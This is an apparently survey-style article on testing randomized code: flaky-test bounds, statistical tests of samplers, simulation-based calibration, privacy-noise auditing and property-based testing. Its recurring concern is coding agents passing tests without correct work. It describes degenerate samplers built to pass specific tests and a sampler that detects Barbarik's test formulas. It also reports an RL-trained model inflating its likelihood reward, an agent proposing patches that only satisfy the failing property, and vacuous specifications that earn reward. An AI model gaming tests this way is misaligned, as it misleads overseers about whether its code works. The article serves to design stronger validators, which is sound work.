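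Counting failures in the 100 runs is not enough for the third step, because a failure that occurs once in 200 runs might not appear among them. FASER instead uses concentration inequalities, which limit how often a random value lies far from its mean. If the recorded values look normally distributed or have light tails, it takes the probability of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations to be at most 1/(6k²). Otherwise it uses a version of Cantelli's inequality, which gives roughly 1/(1 + k²) and needs no assumption about the distribution's shape. Keeping the failure probability at 1% requires an assertion bound about four standard deviations above the mean in the first case and about ten in the second.

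In the cleverhans test, FASER lowered the assertion bound from 0.5 to 0.29, which raised the mutation score from 76.7% to 87.8%. A bound of 0.18 would have raised the score to 95%, but correct code would have passed only 84% of the time.

Xia and colleagues applied FASER to 87 tests from 22 projects and tightened the bounds in 23 of them. The average mutation score of those 23 rose from 36.35% to 52.11%. They proposed 19 of the new bounds to the projects' developers, who had accepted 14 and rejected none when the paper appeared. They also ran ten of the tightened tests 10,000 times each, and correct code passed 99.88% of the time on average and 99.64% in the worst case. The analysis took about 100 processor-hours per test, at an estimated cost of $2.55.

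Even the tightened tests let the average mutant pass in almost half of its runs, and an agent's code may pass more often. A mutant's faults are random, but an agent searching for fast code can keep cutting work until the result is just inside the bound. A tighter bound limits how much work it can cut but doesn't catch results that are too good. For example, the cleverhans assertion doesn't check how far the attack moved each point, so code that ignores the attack's size limit could change every label, score a perfect 0, and pass under any bound.

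### Widening the bound instead

An earlier tool, *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021), moves bounds the other way. It starts from a test known to be flaky and assumes that the code is correct. The next run might exceed the largest value seen so far, so FLEX chooses a bound using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of rare floods. It fits a curve to how quickly recorded values above some threshold become rarer as they increase, then uses the curve to find a bound that correct code should meet in, say, 99.9% of runs.

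One example in the FLEX paper is a test from pyPESTO, a library for estimating a model's parameters. The test draws 1,000 values from a sampler and measures their Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the target distribution. This distance is the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the shares of the two distributions that fall below the threshold. The developers originally required it to be under 0.1, and the test failed in 17 of 500 runs. They accepted FLEX's proposed bound of 0.2, which a million further runs confirmed as the 99.9th percentile of the distance.

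The target in that test has two equal, well-separated peaks. A sampler that puts two-thirds of its draws in one peak and a third in the other is about 0.17 from the target, so it fails the old bound but passes the new one. Dutta and his co-authors were fixing a nuisance for developers who trusted their code. The change is reasonable for those developers, but it would let an agent pass the test with a clearly wrong sampler.

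FLEX proposed a fix for 28 of 35 flaky tests. In 19 cases the fix changed the test's bounds, and in the other 9 it re-ran the test after a failure and failed it only if every run failed. Re-running is even riskier than widening the bound when an agent wrote the code. If a correct program fails 3.4% of runs, allowing a second run cuts its failures to about 0.1%, but a wrong program that passes 30% of single runs will pass 51% of the time.

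With a fixed amount of data, the two tools can reduce false accepts only by allowing more false rejects, and vice versa. A validator can avoid this tradeoff by running the code more times. Averaging the checked value over 25 independent runs divides its standard deviation by five, so the bound can move much closer to the correct mean without causing more false rejects. Whichever method sets the bound, the data should come from a trusted implementation, because a bound fitted to the agent's own code would pass that code even if it is wrong.

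### Later work on randomized tests

FLEX and FASER predate today's coding agents, and both concern accidental bugs. More recent tools have kept the same approach. Yao, Nimje and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks*, generated 21,542 assertions for notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. They ran each notebook 30 times with different seeds and set tolerances with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The tester chooses a confidence level, and a higher level gives a wider tolerance:

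| Confidence level | Tolerance on each side of the mean | Passes on unchanged notebooks | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 standard deviations | 96.93% | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 98.58% | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100.00% | 0.72 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 100.00% | 0.71 |

Raising the tolerance from 10 to 32 standard deviations lowered the mutation score by only one point, probably because many assertions check exact facts, such as a table's column names. The assertions about model performance, which depend most on tolerances, caught only 37% of the mutants with damaged code. An agent optimizing against a tolerance of ten standard deviations could change its results a great deal without failing an assertion.

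Jarma and colleagues measured how often their 17 checks of Bayesian models, 14 of them flaky in theory, are flaky in practice. They paired the checks with suitable models, 59 in all, to make 123 tests, and ran each test 200 times. Only six tests changed verdict between runs, and all six involved complex models from one collection. Two hundred runs would almost certainly reveal a test whose verdict changed in 3% of runs, but would have about an 80% chance of missing one whose verdict changed in one run in 1,000.

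Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Jarma and colleagues confirmed that each check rejects at least one incorrect model, but their attempt to measure fault detection more broadly failed. Most of the 3,797 mutants they made with a standard tool crashed, and those that survived had no significant effect on the model's distributions. They conclude that the field needs mutants designed for statistical mistakes.

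One of their checks also treats a failure to reject the null hypothesis as proof that it is true. The null hypothesis is that a model's posterior, the distribution it infers from the data, has a single peak. With few enough draws, even a posterior with two clear peaks would usually pass. The researchers used the modelling library's default of 1,000 draws in each of four chains. If an agent can change that setting, it can reduce the test's power until its model passes.

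## Samplers that pass statistical tests without sampling correctly

A statistical test detects only faults that change its statistic, however many draws the tester takes. A sampler that always returns zero passes any check that the mean is zero but fails a check of the variance. Another degenerate sampler passes both checks, and for each test added, a more elaborate sampler can pass that one too. The normal samplers described next are constructed examples, and there appears to be no published case of an AI agent submitting one.

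### From alternating signs to a stored table

Suppose the tester takes 1,000 draws from each program, which should sample the standard normal distribution, and runs each test at a significance level of 0.001. The table gives each program's Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance from that distribution, measured as in the pyPESTO test.

| Sampler | KS distance | Tests it passes | Test that rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
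| Always returns 0 | 0.5 | Mean | Variance |
| Alternates between +1 and −1 | 0.34 | Mean, variance | KS distance too large |
| Returns 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles | 0.0005 | Mean, variance, upper KS limit | KS distance too small |
| Returns a stored table of 1,000 genuine draws | usually near 0.026 | Any test of a single run | Comparison of two runs |

The alternating program has a mean of exactly 0 and a variance of exactly 1. A check of higher moments, such as the average fourth power, would catch it, because that average is 1 instead of 3. But a program that returns 0 two-thirds of the time, √3 one-sixth of the time, and −√3 one-sixth of the time matches the first five moments of the normal distribution. A program that returns only a handful of fixed values can match any finite list of moments.

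The KS test compares the whole distribution and rejects a distance above 0.062, so it catches all of these programs. It requires independent draws and an exactly known target distribution. If the tester estimated the mean and variance from the same draws, the 0.062 limit would be too high.

A program can pass the KS test by returning 1,000 evenly spaced quantiles of the normal distribution. Its i-th number is the value below which a fraction (i − 0.5)/1,000 of the distribution lies. The resulting distance of 0.0005 is the smallest possible for 1,000 numbers and far too small to be chance, since a correct sampler produces a distance below 0.011 only about once in 2,000 runs. The test should therefore reject distances below 0.011 as well as those above 0.064, which keeps the total significance level at 0.001. The lower limit makes sense only if the contract asks for independent draws, because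 it would also reject legitimate programs that spread their points evenly to make averages more accurate.

A program can also pass both limits by distorting its quantiles until the KS distance is 0.026, the median for a correct sampler. The KS test doesn't depend on the order of the draws, so the tester might add a check for correlation between consecutive draws. That check would catch quantiles returned in increasing order, but the program could pass it by returning them in a fixed shuffled order.

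An agent that stores a table of genuine draws needs none of this care. If it filled the table without looking at the tests, no test of a single run will reject the table more often than it would reject a correct sampler's output. An agent that knows the tests can choose a table that passes them, just as it might choose a seed that passes.

Running the program twice exposes the table, because both runs return the same numbers. Repeated runs also expose the bent quantiles, because their distance is 0.026 every time, whereas about 95% of a correct sampler's distances fall between 0.015 and 0.047. These comparisons assume that each run gets new random numbers and that the program cannot save anything between runs.

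The program could instead store a million genuine draws and return entries picked at random. Two runs would then differ, but some values would appear more than once. A sample of n draws has about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability one in a million. With 1,000 draws the chance of at least one repeat is 39%, and with 5,000 draws there would be about 12 repeats on average. A correct fp64 sampler would almost never repeat a value in so few draws.

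The tester has an advantage over a program that draws from a stored table, because a table a hundred times larger takes a hundred times as much memory, but the tester needs only ten times as many draws to see repeats. A table of a billion fp64 numbers fills eight gigabytes, and looking up entries in it may well be slower than sampling correctly. The tester loses this advantage when a program can compute its outcomes instead of storing them.

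### Too many outcomes to count

Suppose a program should choose uniformly among k outcomes. Its distance from uniform, d, is the sum over all outcomes of the absolute difference between the actual probability and 1/k. The distance is 0 for a correct sampler and nearly 2 for one that always returns the same outcome. A program that uses only half the outcomes, each equally often, has a distance of 1. Every outcome it returns is valid, and if the tester doesn't know which half it uses, its draws look correct until repeats start to appear. That takes about √k draws. In general, a test that only observes draws needs a number proportional to

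√k / d²

to distinguish a uniform sampler from one at distance d.

This is far too many for some samplers used in practice. Hardware engineers, for example, generate test cases by picking random solutions of a logical formula, where a solution assigns true or false to each variable so that the formula is true. For a formula with 2⁹⁰ solutions, √k is about 35 trillion.

Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, avoid this limit by choosing the formulas that the sampler has to solve. Their tester, Barbarik, works as follows:

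1. Draw one solution from the sampler under test and another from a slower sampler that the tester trusts.
2. Build a new formula with some extra variables. Every solution of it must match one of the two drawn solutions on the original variables, and half must match each.
3. Run the sampler on the new formula and count how often each of the two solutions appears.
4. Reject the sampler if the split is too far from even. Otherwise, repeat with new pairs.

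A uniform sampler produces an even split. The program that uses only half the outcomes draws its own solution from that half, but the trusted sampler's solution comes from the other half about half the time. In those cases, the program returns its own solution every time if it behaves on the new formula as it did on the original. A few pairs are enough to expose it. The number of draws depends on how large a deviation the tester wants to detect, but not on k.

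Chakraborty and Meel used Barbarik to test three samplers on 101 formulas. Barbarik rejected QuickSampler and SearchTreeSampler on every formula, after about 250 draws each time. It accepted UniGen2 on every formula, which took 1.7 million draws. Of the three, only UniGen2 is proven to sample close to uniformly. Ordinary statistical tests in an earlier comparison had not distinguished the three samplers, even with tens of thousands of draws from each. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) extends the method to non-uniform targets.

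Barbarik can accept a bad sampler. Its guarantee of catching bad samplers assumes that the sampler treats the new formula like the original. Chakraborty and Meel call this the non-adversarial sampler assumption. They randomize part of the construction to make the new formulas harder to recognize. But an agent that had read about Barbarik could write a sampler that detects formulas with only two solutions on the original variables and picks between those solutions with a fair coin flip. This sampler would pass even if it were badly skewed on ordinary formulas.

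### A sampler tuned until the tester accepted it

Human programmers have already optimized a sampler against Barbarik. Golia, Soos and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Samplers is Easy*, started from a program that finds a single solution of a formula and made its choices random. They tested the result with Barbarik, changed the settings based on how many formulas it failed on, and repeated this until it failed on none. The finished sampler, CMSGen, passed on all 50 test formulas, as did UniGen3, a newer version of UniGen2. On a separate set of formulas that both could handle, CMSGen was on average more than 420 times as fast as UniGen3.

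Barbarik's formal guarantee was weak in the tests by Golia and colleagues. They set it to guarantee rejection only at a distance of 1.8 or more, whereas Chakraborty and Meel had used 0.9. A program that never returns nine-tenths of the solutions and chooses evenly among the rest has a distance of exactly 1.8. Barbarik may well catch less extreme samplers at this setting, and it still rejected QuickSampler on all 50 formulas.

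Some of the same researchers then built a stricter tester, ScalBarbarik, described in *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers* (Soos, Golia and colleagues, 2022). It also reduces each formula to two solutions on the original variables, but it makes one much harder to find by attaching a puzzle based on a cryptographic hash function. CMSGen restarts its search after every 100 dead ends, which helps it escape unproductive regions but also makes it less likely to reach solutions that take long to find. Over four increasing levels of puzzle difficulty, ScalBarbarik rejected CMSGen on 0, 9, 31 and then all 50 formulas, while it never rejected UniGen3.

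Restarting after 500 dead ends made CMSGen more uniform but slower. ScalBarbarik then needed a much harder puzzle to reject it on every formula. Soos and colleagues expect developers to keep building samplers that pass the current test, and testers to keep designing new tests that reject them.

Golia and colleagues wrote that they did not expect CMSGen to be uniform on every formula. It works well for some purposes, such as generating test suites for configurable software. There, 1,000 samples from CMSGen covered nearly every pair of options on almost all of 110 benchmarks, while QuickSampler covered 51.5% of pairs on average. But without trying to cheat, a few people adjusting a few settings by hand produced a sampler that passed every test they had and failed the next one. An agent could try thousands of variants, including ones that no human designer would consider acceptable.

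### Samplers that ignore their data

Many samplers must respond to data. In a Bayesian model, the prior distribution describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone sees the data, and combining it with the data gives the posterior. For most models, the tester has no correct posterior to compare the sampler's output with.

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, get around this by generating data from known parameters:

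1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model with that value.
3. Give the data to the program and collect L draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than the true value. This count, the rank, lies between 0 and L.
5. Repeat many times and check that all ranks are equally common.

The check works because, given the data, the true value is a random draw from the correct posterior. If the program is correct, its L draws come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among them. If the program's posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside the range of the draws, and ranks near 0 and L become too common.

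A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes this check. The proof takes three steps:

- The true value comes from the prior.
- The program's L draws also come from the prior, independently of the true value.
- All L + 1 numbers are therefore independent draws from one distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to L.

The same argument applies to any quantity calculated from the parameters alone, such as their sum or product. The power of a test based on any such quantity against this program equals the test's significance level. The program is also much faster than real inference.

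Several papers had treated this blind spot as unavoidable. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) remove it by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters. They mainly recommend the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) of the simulated data under a given parameter value. The true value produced the data, so it tends to have a higher likelihood than an unrelated draw from the prior.

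In a small example, the parameter has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data are one measurement of it with an error of the same size. The true value has a higher likelihood than a given draw exactly half the time if the program samples the posterior correctly, but about 70% of the time if it returns prior draws. In a similar model with two parameters and three measurements, Modrák and colleagues found large discrepancies after a handful of simulations.

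Programs that use only part of the data are harder to catch. Modrák and colleagues tested one that ignored the first of three measurements, and checking the likelihood revealed the fault reliably after about 20 simulations. When the program ignored one measurement out of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. Checking the likelihood of the missing measurement alone revealed the fault fairly quickly, but a tester does not usually know which measurements an agent's program skipped. Checking the likelihoods of several random subsets of the data would help, but it would either produce more false rejects or require a stricter limit for each test.

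Testing the likelihood also exposed a program that sampled each parameter correctly but ignored the correlation between parameters, a common shortcut in approximate inference. In a case adapted from a user forum, one of three ways to code a model contained a wrong exponent. The prior density and one of the individual parameters revealed the error quickly, while the likelihood was slow to reveal it. Modrák and colleagues therefore recommend testing the individual parameters, the likelihood, and perhaps a few other quantities chosen for the model.

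They prove that for every wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity exposes it. But the quantity in their proof requires the correct posterior, which the tester doesn't have. No fixed list of quantities catches every error, and they constructed a wrong posterior that passed the check for each individual parameter. They argue that such cases are contrived and unlikely to arise by accident, but that is less reassuring when an agent is searching for programs that pass. Still, their example distorts correct posterior draws, so it takes more work than sampling correctly. An agent rewarded for speed has more reason to skip data or correlations, which are the faults that the likelihood detects best.

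### AI-written models that inflate their scores

The validator has to calculate the likelihood with its own code, because a program that reports its own likelihood can inflate it. In the closest published example of this involving AI, *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write statistical models in PyMC, a Python library. Each program had to explain the results of three coin flips. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to those results, as estimated by running it.

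A valid model of three coin flips assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across the eight possible results. No single probability can exceed 1, so the reward, which is the natural log of a probability, cannot exceed 0 for a valid model. Some of the generated programs earned rewards between 7 and 20 by adding arbitrary terms to their score, in one case labelled "regularisation", the name of a standard modelling technique. A reward of 7 corresponds to a "probability" of about 1,100.

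Karwowski and colleagues detected these programs by estimating all eight probabilities and adding them up. They checked a few programs every five training steps and found one broken model by step 5 in each of two runs. Inflated scores were rare, though, as only 64 of 17,522 working programs earned a positive reward in one run and 42 of 17,042 in the other. Both runs lasted fewer than 30 steps, so they do not show how common the exploit would have become. The prompt also listed the function for adding score terms as a permitted tool.

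These programs were broken models that exploited a score. They did not have to produce draws that pass a statistical test, so the case is only indirect evidence about samplers. It does show that a small model can find a statistical loophole within a few training steps when exploiting it raises the reward.

### Privacy noise that looks right

For some randomized programs, being very close to the correct distribution is not enough. Differential privacy protects the people in a database by adding random noise to published statistics. The usual definition compares two databases that differ in one person's record. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any set of outputs, the probability of an output in that set is at most e^ε times as high for one database as for the other. The output then reveals little about whether that person's record was included.

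Noise can pass a distribution test and still give no privacy. Suppose a clinic publishes the total hours of treatment its patients received, with noise added from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at 0. The true total is 10 without Ann's record and 10.3 with it. To save time, the program returns only noise values that are multiples of 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth). The published number is then a multiple of 2⁻²⁰ exactly when Ann's record is absent, because 10 is such a multiple and 10.3 is not. A single output therefore reveals whether she was a patient.

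With a typical noise value around 1, the rounding changes the KS distance by less than a millionth, so a KS test would need tens of trillions of draws to detect it. Counting repeated values would expose a grid this coarse after several thousand draws, but ordinary fp64 noise has much finer gaps and can leak in the same way. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the textbook method of generating Laplace noise in fp64 can produce only certain numbers. Adding that noise to different true answers gives different sets of possible outputs, and an output that belongs to only one set reveals the true answer. The leak is in the low-order bits, so a test with a numerical tolerance would miss it.

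A tester can look for privacy violations directly. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes the standard approach, which is to search for two neighbouring databases and a set of outputs whose probability differs between them by more than the definition allows. This requires millions of runs and works only if the tester thinks of the right set, which in the clinic example is the multiples of 2⁻²⁰.

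No amount of testing can establish that an unknown program is private. Suppose a program adds perfect noise except that, with probability q, it publishes Ann's record. This violates ε-differential privacy however small q is, because the database without her record can never produce that output. A tester who runs the program m times sees the violation with probability at most mq, which the program's author can make as small as they like by choosing q. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) proves that no finite number of runs can verify ε-differential privacy when the tester knows nothing about how the program works. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends this to tests that only try to disprove privacy, which can find some violations but cannot be guaranteed to find them all.

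In practice, people often accept a weaker definition that allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ. Gilbert and McMillan show that verifying it takes about 1/δ² runs per database, or 10¹⁶ runs for 10⁻⁸, which they give as a typical value of δ. They also prove, more generally, that if r runs per database are enough to verify a guarantee, then r runs are enough to break the privacy of any program that clearly violates it, by telling some pair of neighbouring databases apart. Verifying a guarantee therefore takes at least as many runs as breaking it, and stronger guarantees take more runs to break.

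Testing takes less work if the program's owner supplies a description of its output distribution, even one that the tester does not trust. But a description that omits the low-order bits would also omit the leak. For privacy noise written by an agent, the validator should therefore inspect the source code or require the program to call a noise library that specialists have checked.

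## Property-based testing

In a property-based test, the tester states a condition that every correct output must meet, and a tool searches for an input whose output violates it. The tester doesn't need to know what distribution a sampler should produce, as a distribution check requires, or have a working PyTorch implementation of a kernel, as a comparison against PyTorch requires.

### Generators, properties and shrinking

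A property-based test has three parts:

- The generator produces random inputs of the right kind, such as lists of whole numbers.
- The property is the condition that the output must meet for every such input.
- Shrinking begins once an input fails. The tool tries simpler versions of that input and reports the simplest one that still fails.

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced property-based testing for Haskell programs. Programmers have since reimplemented it for dozens of other languages, and the usual Python version is the Hypothesis library.

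*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates the method with a faulty sorting function. The function takes the first number in a list, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and joins the pieces, but it drops any other number equal to the first. Random lists with repeated numbers expose the bug, and shrinking would typically reduce one to something like [0, 0]. The test checks that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. If it checked only the order, the faulty function would pass on every input, and so would a function that always returns an empty list.

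A property is usually weaker than a full specification, so an incorrect program can satisfy it. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) tests a list-reversal function by applying it twice and checking that the original list comes back. A function that returns its input unchanged passes this test for every list, but would fail a single hand-written test that expects [1, 2, 3] to become [3, 2, 1].

In HPCAgent-Bench, agents fitted code to an input generator they could read. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) argues that nobody can fit an implementation to inputs generated at run time, but this is true only of the individual inputs. Shrinking is also a risk, because the smallest failing input, which helps an honest programmer find the bug, also shows an agent which case to patch.

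### A softmax kernel that returns 1/n

Every row of a softmax output must sum to one. A test for this property rejects both the array of zeros that passes KernelBench's tolerance and the chunked kernel, whose output rows sum to 384. Agarwal and colleagues recommend such checks and write that a kernel cannot satisfy them by accident.

A softmax kernel can make every output row sum to one, apart from rounding, without reading its input. It only has to write 1/n in each position, where n is the row length. KernelBench draws the inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.718 and average 1.718. The correct outputs therefore lie between 0.58/n and 1.58/n. With n at 393,216, the constant is wrong by at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is less than a sixtieth of even the fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

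A comparison that does not depend on the scale of the output catches the constant. If x is a random input, Var the variance and E the average, the norm-wise error is

√(Var(eˣ) / E(e²ˣ)) = √(0.242 / 3.195) ≈ 0.28

Agarwal and colleagues set the limit at 0.02. Their three kinds of check give these results:

| Output | Rows sum to one | Share of output written | Norm-wise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | fails | fails | 100%, fails |
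| Softmax of separate chunks | fails | passes | about 38,300%, fails |
| 1/n everywhere | passes | passes | 28%, fails |

Timing would not reveal the constant either. A kernel that only writes its output moves at most half as much data as a correct one, so its speedup might be two- or threefold, far below the 283-fold speedup that made Agarwal and colleagues suspicious.

The norm-wise error requires a reference output. A tester without one can ask, for each property, which trivial program meets it, and then add a property that excludes that program. For softmax on inputs between 0 and 1, this takes three steps:

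| Property added | A program it excludes | A wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Each row sums to one | Zeros everywhere | 1/n everywhere |
| A larger input gets a larger output | 1/n everywhere | Each input divided by the row's total |
| Two outputs in a row have the ratio e^(difference of their inputs) | Each input divided by the row's total | None, in exact arithmetic |

The last property determines every output in a row up to a common factor, and the sum determines the factor, so together they specify softmax completely. But a real test has a tolerance and a limited range of inputs, so an incorrect program can still pass. For example, a program that replaces eˣ with 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 gets every ratio right to within 2% when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its norm-wise error there is 0.6%, so it also passes the comparison with a reference. For inputs of 0 and 10, it gives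 a ratio of 228 instead of about 22,000. The generator must therefore produce inputs that are far apart.

### Opposing oracles

In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole programming tasks. He argues that a coding agent can't be trusted with a choice between doing something well and doing it badly, so its users should remove the choice. They can do this with executable oracles, tools that automatically check one aspect of the code. He calls the goal of leaving the agent no freedom at all "aspirational".

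His best example comes from compilers, which can often determine some bits of a variable without determining its whole value. A transfer function uses those known bits to work out bits of an operation's result. It is sound if every bit it reports is right, and precise if it reports as many as possible. Either goal is trivial to meet if the other is ignored. A function that reports no bits is sound and fast, and a function that need not be sound can easily be precise.

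Regehr gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex one tool that verified soundness and another that measured precision. Codex produced better transfer functions than he had seen in the LLVM compiler or in his own group's earlier work, which used random search. He had not limited the size of the code, and some of the functions were large.

This is one expert's experience, reported without measurements. The soundness tool also verified its property, whereas a property-based test only checks a sample of inputs. The idea still applies to kernels. A reward for speed favours kernels that skip work, so the tester needs properties that those kernels violate.

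In Regehr's other example, a C compiler written by Claude passed a large set of existing tests but still had 34 bugs that made it compile programs incorrectly. Tools that generate random C programs could easily find these bugs, and Regehr believes the compiler would not have had them if the agent had used such tools from the start. He knows of no good executable oracle for some other qualities, such as a program's architecture, and considers code from current agents unsuitable where those qualities matter.

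### Which properties catch planted bugs

Hughes compared several kinds of property on a binary search tree, a data structure that stores values under keys and keeps the keys in order. He made eight faulty versions of the tree. For seven of them, he measured how many random tests a property needed, on average, before it failed. He left out the eighth because it interfered with the generator.

| Kind of property | Example | Bugs caught | Average tests needed |
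|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The keys of the result are in order | 3 of 8 | not measured |
| Postcondition | After an insertion, a lookup finds the new value | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| Metamorphic | Inserting two different keys in either order gives the same contents | 8 of 8 | 56 |
| Model-based | The result matches the same operation on a simple sorted list | 8 of 8 | 5.8 |

If every operation returned an empty tree, all the validity properties would pass. The bugs-caught column counts a bug if any property of that kind found it, but individual properties often missed bugs. The metamorphic example in the table excludes equal keys, because the later insertion should then determine the stored value. It caught one of the three bugs in insertion, while a version that also covered equal keys caught all three. A tester who narrows a property to stop false rejects can remove the inputs most useful for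 finding bugs.

The model-based properties found bugs in fewer tests because they checked the whole result. One bug took an average of 50 tests to find with a postcondition that looked up a single random key, but only 8.4 with a logically equivalent model-based property. Checking the whole output should help for kernels too, since checking a few random entries will often miss a fault that affects only part of the output.

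Model-based properties require a second implementation. Hughes warns against copying the program's logic into its test, because any misconception would then appear in both. He recommends model-based properties where the model is much simpler than the program. The ratio property for softmax meets that condition because it needs one exponential for each pair of outputs.

Hughes's generator built its random trees by calling the insertion function under test. One planted bug therefore produced invalid trees, which made correct operations fail their tests. For code written by an agent, the more dangerous error is incorrect code passing its tests. If insertion always returned an empty tree, the generator would produce only empty trees, and bugs in the other operations could go undetected. A validator should build its inputs with its own code.

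Eight bugs in one small program are limited evidence, and Hughes did not choose them to satisfy any property.

### The NumPy sampler that returned negative numbers

People who try property-based testing often struggle to think of properties, and language models can help. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads a Python module, infers properties from its code and documentation, tests them with Hypothesis, and reports the failures it judges to be bugs. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 packages, and it wrote 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

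Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% worth sending to the maintainers. They drew the sample from the top 80% of reports, ranked by a language model, so the rate for all 984 reports was probably lower. Of the 21 top-scoring reports in a later ranking, 18 were valid and 17 were worth sending.

One valid report concerned random.wald in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python. The function draws samples from the Wald distribution, which takes only positive values. The agent tested whether all the samples were at least zero and found negative ones when the mean was 100 million and the scale parameter about 1.1. The function was subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which left mostly rounding error.

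The agent also proposed fixing the bug by replacing any negative sample with 0. In another run, which Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing* reproduces, the agent required every sample to be strictly positive, found zeros, and proposed replacing them with a positive number of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Each patch would satisfy the property that had exposed the bug without correcting the sampler, because rounding error also affects positive samples, which both patches leave unchanged.

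Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues say in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that the fix proposed in the second run is wrong. They rewrote the calculation to avoid the subtraction, which reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy's maintainers merged that version.

The agent proposed a degenerate repair even though nobody had rewarded it for making the test pass. An automated loop that accepts any passing patch would have kept the repair, but a test of the distribution could have rejected it. In the second run, two of the ten samples shown were exactly zero, whereas a correct sampler with those settings returns a value below 0.0005 only about once in 200 draws. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a few thousand draws would probably detect the difference, provided that the generator produced such extreme settings.

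The agent also produced false alarms. It reported that a date library placed Easter on a Friday in some years, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function used a different calendar. The test in that report is also defective because it catches and ignores every exception, including the one Python raises when an assertion fails, so it passes whatever date the library returns.

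Later agents find more bugs. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing ones that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger. The models they evaluated found between 42% and 83% of them when told to write property-based tests. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reached 88% on the same bugs with Claude Opus 5. For *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) filed 180 bug reports about ten real programs, including databases, compilers and deep-learning libraries. Other people had already reported 44 of those bugs, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest.

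### When the agent writes its own properties

In all those studies, the agent that wrote the properties had not written the code and gained nothing if the code passed. An agent that writes both can succeed by choosing properties that its code already satisfies. It can do this without intending to, because weak properties are also easier to write. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of checking that the length of a list is at least zero, which no program can fail.

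In ordinary use, agents seem to write weak checks only slightly more often than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classified the checks in open-source tests and called a check weak if, for example, it only confirmed that a result existed. About 14% of the agents' checks were weak, compared with 12% of those that people wrote.

Weak properties do much more harm when an agent is optimizing against them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write code that a verifier could prove correct. In one task, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that returned a constant could earn the full reward. Better input generators would not have helped, because a proof already covers every possible input. A model that writes its own specification can also make it vacuous. *SpecRL*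 (2026) gives zero reward for conditions such as "true", because otherwise a vacuous specification that verifies could outscore a serious attempt that fails.

Reading the code first also biases the properties toward what the code already does. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write specifications for programs that did not meet their written requirements. When a specification wrongly accepted such a program, the usual reason was that the model had followed the faulty code. Less often, the specification was merely too weak. With GPT-5.5, following the code accounted for 82% of the false accepts.

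Shukla and colleagues describe a chat application that implements the same permission rule in two places, with conflicting results. An agent that had seen only the code noticed the conflict but proposed changing the correct implementation. Another agent, which had first written down properties from the requirements, proposed changing the incorrect one.

Working from the requirements misses some bugs, though. Across 25 applications, the two agents together found 169 probable bugs, as judged by a separate language model. Both agents found 70 of these. Only the agent that started from the requirements found another 56, and only the agent that saw just the code found the remaining 43, which were often crashes on malformed input that no requirement mentioned.

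Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured the effect of giving the test writer a specification. Models first wrote small Python functions from short descriptions that left out some edge cases, and 30 of these drafts were wrong. Another model then wrote tests without seeing the code:

| What the test writer had | Wrong drafts caught |
|---|---|
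| The short description | 0 of 30 |
| The description and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The description, for property-based tests | 28 of 30 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The full specification as rules, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

Property-based tests did nearly as well as the full specification, but two of the 15 sets rejected the correct reference program. Both required an error for the Roman numeral IIII, which the specification allowed. An agent rewarded for passing those tests would have had to break correct code. The specification relied heavily on its rules about invalid input, and removing them cut the number of drafts it caught from 30 to 6.

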